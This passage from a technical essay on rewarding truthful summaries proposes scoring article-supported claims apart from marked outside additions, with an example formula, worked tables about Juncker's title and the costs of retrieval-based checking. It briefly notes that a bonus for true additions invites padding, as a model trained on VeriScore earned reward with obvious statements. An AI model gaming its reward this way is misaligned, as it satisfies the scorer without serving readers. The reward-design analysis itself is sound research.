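Wang and colleagues also give each summary only one score, a faithfulness reward, under which both Juncker titles fail. Their model may become more truthful in open-ended answers without learning to prefer true additions in summaries.

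### Recent work on summaries

Summarisation research in 2026 includes checks against sources beyond the article, but the clearest examples do not use them as rewards. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) checks each claim in a news summary against the first 2,000 characters of the article, the opening sections of three Wikipedia pages and five web search results. A jury of several language models receives all the evidence under separate headings, so it can distinguish support in the article from support elsewhere.

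This method was tested on SummEdits, where every correct summary is faithful to its article and every incorrect one is a slightly altered version of a correct one. The test therefore does not show whether the jury would accept a true claim that is absent from the article. The limit of 2,000 characters would also cut off the end of a typical XSum article, so the jury could mistake a supported claim for an addition.

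*MaxIM* trains a summariser with reinforcement learning, but it evaluates truthfulness by comparing how well the observed text supports two summaries. This standard does not favour a true claim absent from the text over a false one.

### Scoring additions separately

A reward for summaries could instead score article content and outside facts separately. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) defines a faithfulness check and a factual-correctness check that could provide these scores. A text fails the factual-correctness check only if it contains a contradiction or an untrue factual claim, so a summary with Juncker's true title would pass.

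Adding such scores together has already been done for long answers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a weighted sum that rewards a model for recalling facts on a verified checklist, for being accurate about them, and for making true claims beyond the checklist.

In a summary, the scorer has to know which claims the summariser presents as article content. The summariser could mark each addition and name its source, as in "Mr Juncker (background: president of the European Commission, Euronews)". One possible reward, with invented weights, is

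R = 1 − 0.5·U + 0.1·S − 0.4·C − 0.1·N

U is the number of unmarked claims that the article does not support. S is the number of marked additions that outside evidence supports, C the number it contradicts, and N the number it neither supports nor contradicts. If the evidence shows that Juncker was president of the European Commission, the versions of the summary score as follows.

| Version | Article part | Background part | Total |
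|---|---|---|---|
| "Mr Juncker" | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| "European Commission President", marked | 1.0 | +0.1 | 1.1 |
| "European Council President", marked | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Either title, unmarked | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

A summariser gains nothing by presenting an addition as one of the article's claims, because a title not marked as an addition scores lower than a marked one, even when the marked one is false. If the evidence covers the subject, adding a marked fact raises the expected score only when the fact is more than 80% likely to be true, because a false addition lowers the score four times as much as a true one raises it.

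The table shows what training on this reward could achieve, according to the general formula from Korbak and colleagues. It uses the anchor probabilities from the earlier example, sets the penalty weight β to 0.1, and assumes that the anchor model already marks its additions.

| Version | Anchor model | After training, if the evidence gives his office | After training, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
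| No title | 30% | 19.6% | 53.8% |
| True title, marked | 45% | 80.1% | 29.7% |
| False title, marked | 25% | 0.3% | 16.5% |

Evidence about his office raises the odds of the true title against the false one from 1.8:1 to about 267:1. If the evidence does not mention his office, both titles lose 0.1 and the odds do not change.

This kind of reward could also handle articles that are wrong or out of date. A summary could report that the article gives the number of asylum seekers as 12,000, and add as background that the Commission's proposal gives 120,000. The article supports one claim and the proposal supports the other, so neither part of the reward penalises the correction. A summariser could mention a retraction notice or the death of a pope in the same way.

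The bonus for true additions could encourage padding. A summariser could earn 0.1 for each well-known fact it adds about Europe, much as the model trained on VeriScore gained from obvious statements. Setting the bonus to zero removes this incentive. The true title would then keep the anchor model's odds of 1.5 to 1 relative to the version without a title, and false titles would still lose 0.4.

Some readers, such as lawyers studying a contract, may not want outside facts in a summary, even true ones. Marking these facts lets a program hide them for those readers only. It also prevents other readers from mistaking them for something the article reported.

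### The limits of retrieved evidence

Outside evidence lets a reward check more claims, but not all of them, because a claim can be true in one world and false in another even when both have the same article, summary and evidence E. A search will almost always find evidence that settles a claim about Juncker's office. It may find nothing about the name of a café or a local police officer, and the developer must then decide how to treat the claim without knowing whether it is true.

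The evidence can also be wrong or come from the wrong date, as with Wikidata's entry for the US presidency. If the summariser chooses the page it cites, the scorer checks the addition against only that page, so an unreliable page can support a false claim. Letting the scorer search independently reduces this risk, though independent sources may repeat the same mistake.

Checking claims beyond the article also requires choosing which sources to check them against. *HALoGEN* assigns a single source of truth to each of its tasks, but notes that other researchers could choose different sources, or interpret the same ones differently, and reach different verdicts. A reward based on the chosen sources trains the summariser to agree with them.

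Checking additions during training is also slow. A typical run by Chen and colleagues produced 256,000 answers (2,000 steps, 16 requests per step and eight answers per request). If each answer contained five claims and each claim needed up to five searches, as in SAFE, the run could require 6.4 million searches. Chen and colleagues avoided this by saving the pages in advance and checking each answer as a whole, which made training two to four times as fast as with VeriScore.

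Saving pages in advance works less well when the summariser adds something unexpected. For example, pages collected about the asylum plan may not give a minister's age. A developer could save pages about every person and organisation in the article, and run a new search only when they do not cover a marked addition. This would keep most of the speed, but a scorer that rejects only contradictions would need a way to detect that a claim is missing from the saved pages.
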